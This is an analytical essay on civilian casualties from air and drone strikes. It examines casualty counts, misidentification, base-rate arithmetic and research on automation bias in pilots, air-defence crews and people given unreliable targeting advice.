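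Visiting strike sites is the most direct way to check an official count. For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed three areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State had recently held and identified 103 air strikes. They interviewed survivors and witnesses, and compared what they found with satellite images and the American-led coalition's own records. One strike in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's published figures implied about one in 157. Many of the deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with fighters.

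The survey covered only three populated areas, while the air war also included strikes on tanks, oil wells and positions in open country, so its rate may be too high for the coalition's strikes in general. The sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative to account for a factor of 31, though, and a much larger count also found a wide gap. Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm, gathers local news reports and social media posts and grades each claim by the strength of its evidence. It estimated that the coalition's war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria had killed between about 8,000 and 13,000 civilians, while the coalition acknowledged about 1,400. The coalition's reviewers started from strike logs and video, and they set aside many claims they could not match to a known strike.

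### Are drones worse than crewed aircraft?

In 2013 Lewis completed a classified study of air attacks in Afghanistan for an American military office that draws lessons from operations. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) reports that the study compared drones with crewed aircraft from mid-2010 to mid-2011. A drone attack was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as an attack by a crewed aircraft. When attacks did cause civilian casualties, the number was similar for both kinds of aircraft, according to the study's summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*.

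The tenfold difference is therefore in the share of attacks that harm civilians, though the Guardian's report that drone strikes had "caused 10 times more civilian casualties" sounds like it refers to total casualties. If drones carried out far fewer attacks than jets, they could harm civilians in a much higher share of attacks and still kill fewer civilians overall.

The result surprised people because drones carry good cameras and small weapons and can wait for hours. CNA (2018), in a paper on autonomous weapons, attributes it to how forces used the aircraft. Drone operations had a complicated chain of command, and information did not flow well through it. CNA also says that commanders' confidence in the cameras and precise weapons had led forces to adopt inadequate targeting procedures. This fits Uruzgan, where analysts watching the video could not speak to the captain who made the decision.

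Only the executive summary of the study is public, so outsiders can't see how many incidents the ratio is based on. A tenfold ratio could mean 20 per cent against 2 per cent, or 1 per cent against 0.1 per cent. The CNA paper limits the finding to that period and setting.

Drones and jets may also have flown different missions. If jets mostly attacked people who were already shooting at soldiers, while drones mostly attacked people whom analysts had watched and judged suspicious, drone crews would make more identification errors even if they were equally skilled. An ideal comparison would match attacks by mission, place and time available, but the public summary does not give enough detail to tell how far Lewis did this.

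An April 2016 analysis concluded that drone strikes outside battlefields were much less precise than crewed air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That July, one of its two authors revisited the claim for the Council on Foreign Relations, using only government data. But the low rate for Iraq and Syria depends on the coalition's own count, which Khan and Gopal later found to be too low by a factor of 31 in the places they surveyed. The difference between the rates may therefore reflect how thoroughly officials looked for civilian deaths in each war more than how precise the aircraft were.

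There is better evidence that procedures affect the rate. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) defines the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total number of strikes. CNA's analysts monitored this rate each month for the international force in Afghanistan. In January 2011, halfway through the period of the drone study, they saw it rising for several types of operation. They alerted headquarters, commanders made changes, and the rate fell again. Civilian harm had also fallen by 20 per cent within a year of an earlier set of changes, which included new rules for air strikes. CNA helped to design the measures it assessed and had no comparison group, but the timing is consistent with its view that they reduced harm.

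Lewis and Ilachinski also warn against using the rate to rank armed forces. The rate depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately hides among civilians, so a rise does not always mean a force has become careless.

### How much of the harm comes from misidentification?

The best-known figures on intended targets come from Operation Haymaker, an American special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. According to military documents that The Intercept published in *The Drone Papers* (2015), its air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom 35 were the intended targets. In one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets.

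The documents can't show how many of these nine in ten were civilians, because the military labelled unidentified men as enemies killed in action unless evidence emerged that they were not. Some were probably fighters travelling with the wanted man. The documents also don't show how often the attackers struck the wrong person. If a missile kills its target and four companions, 80 per cent of the dead are "not intended", even though the attackers identified the target correctly.

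CNA analysts tried to measure misidentification directly by reconstructing incidents in which American forces in Afghanistan had harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of these incidents, the forces had mistaken civilians for valid targets and deliberately attacked them. Commanders had assumed that most of the victims were bystanders near a valid target, and measures against collateral damage had failed partly because they did not address misidentification.

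The figure has become standard, but sources differ on what it counts. CNA's 2018 paper says that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties, while Lewis and Ilachinski, and a later article in Lawfare, say it caused about half of the incidents. The two shares would be equal only if misidentification and collateral damage harmed the same number of people per incident on average. The figure also covers more than air strikes. At checkpoints, most of the harm came from soldiers shooting at drivers who hadn't noticed their signals to stop and whom they mistook for attackers.

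Misperception, one of two kinds of misidentification, happens when civilians look or behave like a threat. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, who had come under attack every day for a week, saw four people moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and their commander approved an attack. It killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

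In a misassociation, correct information about a real target is attached to someone else. A drone crew might follow a fighter's car into traffic and end up following a different one, or might hand over a target to another crew that then watches the wrong house. This can happen even when the civilians do nothing that looks suspicious. Because the crew believes the target has already been identified, it may not look closely again.

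Collateral damage can also occur because attackers fail to see civilians. In most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. Families were inside buildings that looked empty, or someone walked into the area just before impact. Drone operators often zoom in on the target shortly before firing, which makes it harder to notice anyone approaching. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of operations into 12 pathways to harm.

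A later review of Pentagon files found misidentification in a smaller share of cases than CNA had found in Afghanistan. For the New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), Khan obtained more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State and visited many of the sites. The military's reviewers attributed 4 per cent of cases to misidentification. At the sites her team visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

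Forces may have trouble recognising their own misidentifications, which would explain the difference between the reviewers' figure and the one from the sites. The share may be lower than in Afghanistan partly because aircraft bombed buildings with people hidden inside in cities such as Mosul, so there were more ways for a strike on a correctly identified target to kill civilians. Airwars researchers also analysed declassified Pentagon documents and found that poor surveillance video had contributed to civilian harm in several cases.

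In an interview for PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis said he had repeatedly seen the patterns of the 2021 Kabul strike in thousands of strikes. Two senior American commanders said there were no systemic problems. In Lewis's evidence, the same mistakes recur across units, years and countries, which supports his view of the causes. But a collection of harmful incidents can't show how rare they are among all strikes, because it leaves out the strikes that went well.

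### Why the error rate remains unknown

Measuring how accurately attackers identify people requires four numbers: fighters struck, fighters let go, civilians struck and civilians left alone. Casualty records cover only the people struck, and even those records are poor, because many of the dead have not been identified as fighters or civilians and nobody visits most of the sites.

Decisions not to strike leave even less evidence. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so it moved to get a different view and saw that the two were children. No casualty database would include this correct identification. If the two had been planting a bomb and the crew had flown away, it might never have learned of its mistake. Without a record of such cases, nobody can calculate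 how often crews judge people correctly.

Better records would still help. In 2014 Lewis urged the government to gather accurate casualty figures for its drone strikes and submit them to congressional oversight, Galey (2014) reported for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Lewis's book with Vavrichek proposed reviewing past strikes using video and intelligence that only the government holds, together with information from organisations on the ground. After the Pentagon adopted a plan on civilian harm in August 2022, it hired about 166 people to reduce it, according to Lawfare. Such staff could investigate more strikes and record them all in the same way, but they would also need to sample decisions to hold fire.

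A single error rate would not apply across missions. A crew watching a gun position under fire has an easier task than a crew looking for one fighter in a town. The difference depends on the base rate, meaning the share of people in view who are valid targets, which matters as much for human judgments as for software.

### What a 90 per cent accurate judgment is worth

In an invented example, analysts watch 10,000 men in a district, of whom 200 are fighters. They correctly identify 90 per cent of the fighters and 90 per cent of the civilians. They therefore flag 180 fighters, but they also wrongly flag 980 of the 9,800 civilians. Only about 16 per cent of the 1,160 men they flag are fighters.

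The analysts have still correctly judged 9,000 of the 10,000 men they watched, an accuracy of 90 per cent. But if a commander attacks every man they flagged, 84 per cent of the men attacked will be civilians.

If their accuracy stays the same and only the number of fighters changes, the results are as follows:

| Fighters among 10,000 men | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged men who are fighters |
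|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 998 | 2% |
| 200 | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

Analysts who trained in an area where half the men they watched were fighters will be right about nine in ten of the men they suspect there. If they move to a district with few fighters and judge in the same way, they will be wrong about most of the men they suspect. They may not notice, because their work hasn't changed and they rarely learn who was killed.

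A second source can greatly reduce the number of civilians wrongly flagged as fighters. Suppose that an informant network also judges 90 per cent of fighters and civilians correctly, and that its mistakes are independent of the analysts' mistakes. It would also flag 162 of the 180 flagged fighters and 98 of the 980 flagged civilians. Of the 260 men flagged by both sources, 62 per cent would be fighters. A third source, equally accurate and independent, would raise this to 94 per cent.

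The starting odds that a man is a fighter are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian (90 per cent against 10), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by nine. One flag gives 9 to 49, two give 81 to 49, and three give 729 to 49. Requiring more sources to agree also lets more fighters escape. The analysts alone miss 20 of the 200, but if both sources must agree, 38 are missed.

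All of this depends on the sources making independent mistakes. Suppose the second source is another team of analysts watching the same video. They mistake the same shovel for a rifle, and they repeat 60 per cent of the first team's false alarms. The men flagged by both teams now include 162 fighters and 588 civilians, so only 22 per cent are fighters. The second report therefore helps the commander very little.

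Sources that look separate can depend on each other in the same way. In Uruzgan, the drone crew's reports of fighters seemed to the captain to confirm the radio intercepts, but the intercepts had led the crew to expect fighters.

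## What did earlier automated weapons and decision aids show about over-reliance?

A person who checks a computer's proposal is meant to be a second, independent source, but the check is worth little if they stop looking for other evidence once they have the computer's answer. Psychologists began testing whether people do this in aircraft cockpits in the early 1990s, long before armies had software that proposed people as targets.

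### Pilots and the wrong engine

By the 1980s, computers flew airliners for most of a journey and monitored their engines. Safety researchers used "complacency" to describe crews who stopped watching an autopilot that had never failed. In 1992, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested pilots in a simulator with an engine fire and an electronic checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75 per cent of these pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

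Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka named this tendency automation bias in 1996. Two years later they and their colleagues published an experiment with 25 airline pilots. During simulated flights the automation sometimes failed to carry out a change of altitude, heading or radio frequency. It gave no warning, but the displays showed the failure. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. A false message also reported an engine fire, and all 21 pilots who responded to it shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed a fire. Most of them later remembered seeing further signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, so they could have told an investigator in good faith that they had checked.

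In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 80 students. The students watched gauges in a flight-like task, and half of them had a computer that warned of problems and recommended responses. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce a problem, students who had it noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time, while those without it noticed the same problems 97 per cent of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

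### Not looking, and looking without effect

Skitka and Mosier thought people used the computer's answer to save themselves the effort of searching for information, while other researchers put more weight on excessive trust in machines. Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to separate weak automation bias, where someone follows the machine without consulting easily available evidence, from strong automation bias, where someone follows the machine despite knowing of contrary evidence. An officer who approves a strike without opening the video shows the weak form, while one who watches it, sees a child and still approves the strike because of a label shows the strong form, so putting the video in front of both officers would help only the first.

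Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that attention links automation complacency and automation bias. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything, so he watches a reliable system less and spends the time on other tasks. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages him to watch it even less. When the system does fail, he may not be looking at the raw data. He may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, because he is thinking about something else or has already made up his mind.

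Experts make these errors too, perhaps because years of work with a system that seldom fails teach them to stop checking it. Mosier's team found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, however, experience partly protected radiologists from bad suggestions. The radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

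### Redirecting missiles and pairing targets

The American engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain studied the risk of over-reliance with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was then designing. An operator can redirect the missile in flight, for example when an enemy air-defence radar suddenly switches on. A strike can include up to 128 missiles, and somebody has to decide quickly which to divert. For *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and a printed table showing which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to decide. Each student solved one problem with the table alone and another with added symbols that ranked the possible missiles. For half of the students, the top recommendation was wrong because the ranking did not account for a piece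 of intelligence.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. This second result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to take into account, which may have made their problem harder even without a computer. Cummings and Guerlain say that the test does not establish cause and effect.

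They nevertheless dropped the ranking from the next prototype. The computer would find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, a tedious search with a definite answer, and the operator would choose among them unaided. They reasoned that the choice could depend on information the computer didn't have, such as a warning that another target would soon appear.

An experiment by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman, published in 2007, supports this division. Eighteen people in a simulated command post had seconds to match enemy targets with the friendly units best placed to attack them. One version of the software organised the relevant information, and three others recommended what to do. The software was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When it was right, people worked faster than they did by hand. When software that was right 80 per cent of the time made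 a mistake, participants lost more accuracy if it had recommended an action than if it had only organised the information. When software that was right 60 per cent of the time made a mistake, accuracy fell in both cases.

Both simulations concern which weapon to send at a target that somebody has already identified. Participants did not have to judge whether the people at the target were fighters. Unlike an officer trying to interpret a drone's video, they also had rules that made one answer correct.

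### Why a better aid can leave more errors

Rovira's team also found that people are worse at catching a machine's mistakes when it makes few of them, which is the usual pattern in this research. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer monitored the engines. They caught about 33 per cent of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all the failures when they had only the engines to watch, so workload was a large part of the problem.

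A better system can therefore result in more wrong decisions, although it need not. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 proposals that a person checks:

| Software is right | Wrong proposals | Share the person catches | Wrong proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Improving the software from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy halves its mistakes, but 30 more of them get through because the person's checking worsens faster than the software improves. At 99 per cent, the fewest mistakes get through, but the person catches only one per 1,000 proposals. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the software's accuracy, even if the rules require human approval.

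Some relaxation in monitoring an automated system is sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal operator has to divide attention and will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show over-reliance, an experimenter has to establish how often people ought to check and then find that they check less. Many studies skip this step and report only the missed failures. The 1999 gauge experiment is stronger because its control group shows what people notice without the computer.

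Heavy workload cannot fully explain automation bias either. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the bias among people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in an X-ray or interpreting a heart trace. Lyell and Coiera pointed to verification effort, which is how much information a person must gather and combine to check the advice. A pilot can check a reported change of altitude with one look at the altimeter, but an analyst might have to go through months of calls and movements to check whether a man belongs to the armed group that software has linked him to. If verification effort drives the bias, the analyst is more prone to it than the pilot, even with no other work to do.

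### Supervising drones with an imperfect alarm

Air forces have long wanted one operator to supervise several drones, which would require more automation and leave less time to check each part of it. In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) had volunteers run several simulated drones. Their tasks included analysing images and authorising weapon release. More frequent events made them feel more stressed and burdened. A higher level of automation changed how much they relied on the software but did not reduce the workload they reported. People with more video-gaming experience performed better and felt less distress.

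How an operator relies on an alarm also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Researchers use "compliance" for acting because an alarm has sounded, and "reliance" for leaving things alone because it is silent. (Elsewhere, reliance has its ordinary meaning.) Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, argued that different errors affect each. Their volunteers flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for equipment faults with the help of an automatic warning. False alarms made people respond less well to the warnings. When the system missed faults, people watched the instruments more closely themselves, and their other tasks suffered.

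False alarms are usually more noticeable than missed events, so people may simply have been reacting to whichever error they saw. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 people and a collision-avoidance aid for drones, making both kinds of error equally noticeable. People complied more with an aid that tended to miss collisions, but relied more on one that tended to give false alarms. Their trust fell by a similar amount with either aid, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in their behavior.

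Much of this adjustment is reasonable, because an aid's alarms deserve more attention if it seldom gives false ones. But it also means that changing the threshold at which targeting software flags someone does not remove human error, because users respond to the new pattern of mistakes. If the software flags every possible fighter, it will produce many false alarms, and users may learn to dismiss its alarms, including the correct ones. If it flags only the clearest cases, it will miss more fighters, and users are likely to act more readily on each name it produces, even though some of those people will still be civilians.

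### Patriot, 2003

Air-defence crews had used automated weapons in combat for years before drones carried missiles. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Both systems offer similar modes, according to Kahn and colleagues' comparison. A person can identify and engage everything by hand, the system can identify threats for a person to engage, or the system can fire by itself unless somebody stops it.

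During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. In a third incident, an aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because an operator has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training emphasized drill over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. That person could have stopped the shot by doing nothing, and so still held the decision.

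Researchers commonly cite the Patriot missile system as an example of automation bias in combat, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that operators followed its classification despite having noticed errors in some of its displays. In the Tornado case, however, the crew had little other information to check the classification against. A British inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery was missing part of its communications equipment. A crew that acts on wrong information when it has nothing else makes a commission error, but that does not necessarily show bias. It is easier to fault the Army for preparing crews to act quickly and trust the system when most of the aircraft they would see were friendly.

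In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the shootdowns to a chain of human and technical failures. It also pointed to the scale of the air war, in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The systems had perhaps millions of opportunities to misread a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could be expected to kill someone. Iraq launched few missiles, so real threats were a tiny share of the objects on a Patriot screen.

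### Vincennes, 1988

The Navy had taken a different approach with Aegis. Several sailors took part in identifying each aircraft, and their training manuals warned that parts of the equipment could fail. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship, but the radar data showed it climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. The captain ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655.

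Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that a preference for human judgment carries its own risk. If the crew had read out what Aegis recorded, the captain would have heard that the aircraft was climbing. But the case is one of confirmation bias, much like Uruzgan, and fits algorithm aversion poorly. There is no sign that the sailors considered the system's data and rejected it because it came from a machine. The Navy's own investigators thought that stress had led the sailors to unconsciously distort the data to match the attack they expected. The crew had intelligence warnings of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck an American frigate, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

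The equipment also contributed. The investigation found that a sailor had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, because his identification device was still pointed at the airport. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and work out whether it was rising or falling. Aegis recorded the right data but did not present it in a form that a frightened crew could use within a few minutes.

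In both cases crews expected an attack and had very little time. The Patriot operators accepted a wrong machine classification, while the *Vincennes* crew did not rely on correct machine data, so a general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have prevented only one of the two disasters. Two disasters cannot show which error is more common, because here too nobody has comparable records of correct decisions.

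### What reduced the bias

Accountability reduced errors in the laboratory, but the effect depended on what people were accountable for. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. In the 1998 study of airline pilots, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no measurable difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. It is hard to tell from the pilot study whether feeling accountable made pilots more careful or the reverse.

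Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy did not help in the largest of these experiments. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The source tables were on the screen, so participants had the evidence they needed to catch mistakes. The experiment also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether participants only had to flag a wrong figure or also had to type in the right one.

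According to the version of *Bias in the Loop* in the Harvard Data Science Review, neither the bonus nor the early suggestions made a meaningful difference, but the small extra task of typing the right figure led people to correct less and accept more wrong suggestions. People's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in a separate survey, was the strongest predictor of how well they did. Sceptics caught more errors, which someone who rejected everything would also do, but they were more accurate overall as well. A targeting office could easily create the same imbalance between accepting and correcting, for instance by requiring a written reason to reject a proposal and only a click to accept it.

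Skitka and Mosier found that pairs of students missed as many of the computer's errors as people working alone, even though adding a second person is a common safeguard. Teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. In a further experiment with professional airline crews, published in 2001, neither this kind of training nor a display prompt to verify the automated information had a detectable effect.

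Seeing an automated aid fail seems to reduce over-reliance more than being warned that it can. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant data, though still not all of it. Armies could give their staff similar experience by planting wrong proposals in exercises, which would also show how many the staff catch.

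People can also form their own judgment before they see the software's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with a task about the nutritional content of meals. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although people liked them less. Deciding first also leaves a record of the person's initial judgment, so a supervisor can see how often people change their decisions after seeing the software's suggestion and whether those changes are improvements. It takes longer, and it offers little protection if the person and the software rely on the same faulty intelligence.

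Explanations have a weaker record. In a 2025 review of 35 studies, Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti concluded that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that a poor explanation can increase misplaced trust. They favour designs that make people verify the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly propose software that questions the user's reasoning or presents grounds for doubting a recommendation. The failure of the cockpit prompts is a reason for caution, because a person can dismiss a question as easily as a warning. It seems to matter whether the user has to do some of the judging himself before he can go on.

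### From cockpits and hospitals to strikes

Automation bias has appeared among pilots, radiologists and students, so it would be surprising if military staff were immune. It is much harder to estimate the size of the effect in military staff from these studies. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of slides by a co-author of the collision-avoidance experiment, points out that earlier experiments used aids with unrealistically high error rates of about 30 per cent. Experimenters need frequent errors to collect enough data. An operator whose system fails once in a thousand cases may check it far less than the volunteers in those experiments did.

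Laboratory tasks also make contrary evidence unusually clear. The students watching gauges knew that the gauges were right. In Uruzgan and Kabul, the video fitted both an innocent and a hostile explanation, so a person who distrusted a label could not have checked it at a glance. That difficulty probably increases the bias. The ambiguity also makes the bias harder to recognise, because it is hard to say what a careful person would have concluded.

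Other differences may have the opposite effect. Soldiers train for longer than students, and some distrust new software, so they may reject good advice more often. Asking them how much they trust automation is not a dependable way to find out. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found that aviators' reported trust was not enough to predict how they used automation in a simulator. Researchers have to observe what military people do when the advice is wrong, as they did in a recent experiment with cadets.

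## Do people follow targeting software when it is wrong?

In three experiments, people received unreliable advice during a simulated military identification task. In one, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when a robot contradicted them. In another, military cadets followed wrong advice in only about one trial in twenty-five. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers counted. The rest seems to depend on how well people could judge the target themselves.

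### Random advice from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 558 people control of a simulated armed drone. The sample included 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing would not avoid harm.

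Each of the 12 rounds began with eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for about two-thirds of a second. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. After hearing the robot's opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

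The robot analysed nothing, though its script described it as able to process images but fallible. It disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whatever the right answer was, and they never learned during the task whether they had been right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. When it agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) rounds the students' fall to one from about 70 to about 50 per cent, but that applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, the students' accuracy fell to about 63 per cent.

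Random advice could push the online group's accuracy below 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, because a robot that contradicts somebody who is usually right will usually be wrong. There were only two possible answers, so when the students were right 72 per cent of the time, the robot was wrong in about 72 per cent of the cases where it contradicted them.

The students still kept some of their own judgment. If their first answers were as accurate in the contradicted rounds as overall, the published averages imply that they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. People who changed their minds had also been less confident in their first answers. For the online group, the same calculation implies that people changed right answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. The accuracy of that group's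 first answers may therefore have been different in the contradicted rounds than overall.

The participants didn't know the robot's advice was random. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and people who believe a robot is better than they are have good reason to switch to its answer. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without evidence of its accuracy. The frequent disagreements were only a weak clue that it was unreliable. It contradicted the students in six of the 12 rounds, while a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have contradicted a typical student in about four.

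The robot's agreement was just as uninformative, yet it raised participants' confidence by about 16 points out of 100. In a command post, an officer who hears that the software agrees with an analyst may likewise feel much surer of a target, even though the software has added no information.

Participants were less willing to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might therefore resist wrong advice to kill more than wrong advice to hold fire. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion only in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike one, so social pressure from a talking robot can't explain most of the effect. But nobody received advice from a person, so the experiment does not show that people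 defer to machines more than to other people.

The same willingness to switch would have helped if the advice had been good. At the students' estimated rates, an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time and made its mistakes independently of theirs would have raised their accuracy from 72 to about 86 per cent. An adviser that was right less than about two-thirds of the time would have lowered it. These estimates assume that people would treat a good adviser as they treated the random one, but in practice they tend to check a reliable system less.

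### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared advice from software with the same advice from a person. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

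Participants practised five times, with no time limit and with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer they usually received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep their answer or change it. The screen described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Suggestions were right or wrong at random. In about one round in nine there was no suggestion, and the first answer stood.

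Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to trusting it the right amount. They scored each person's AI background by combining measures of knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (such as having followed AI in the news) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications). In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

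They explain the curve's shape with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding of it. But the curve includes every change of answer after AI advice, even changes from wrong to right, so it measures how often people relied on the AI, and only some of that was over-reliance. Someone who accepted all the good suggestions and none of the bad ones would score higher than someone who ignored the AI.

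The high end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest scores were near 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn's appendix has more direct evidence on whether knowing about AI helps. It covers people who had done badly during practice and who changed their answer because the AI contradicted them. About half of these changes were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI may be better at telling when to follow it, although they may also differ in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

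Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, even though they had unlimited time and could see the whole aircraft. People who got none right later changed their answer after more than 25 per cent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

People changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for the AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

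### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Officers under pressure to act fast might rely on software more than civilians do, but the cadets' instruction in military decision-making and in working with AI might lead them to rely on it less.

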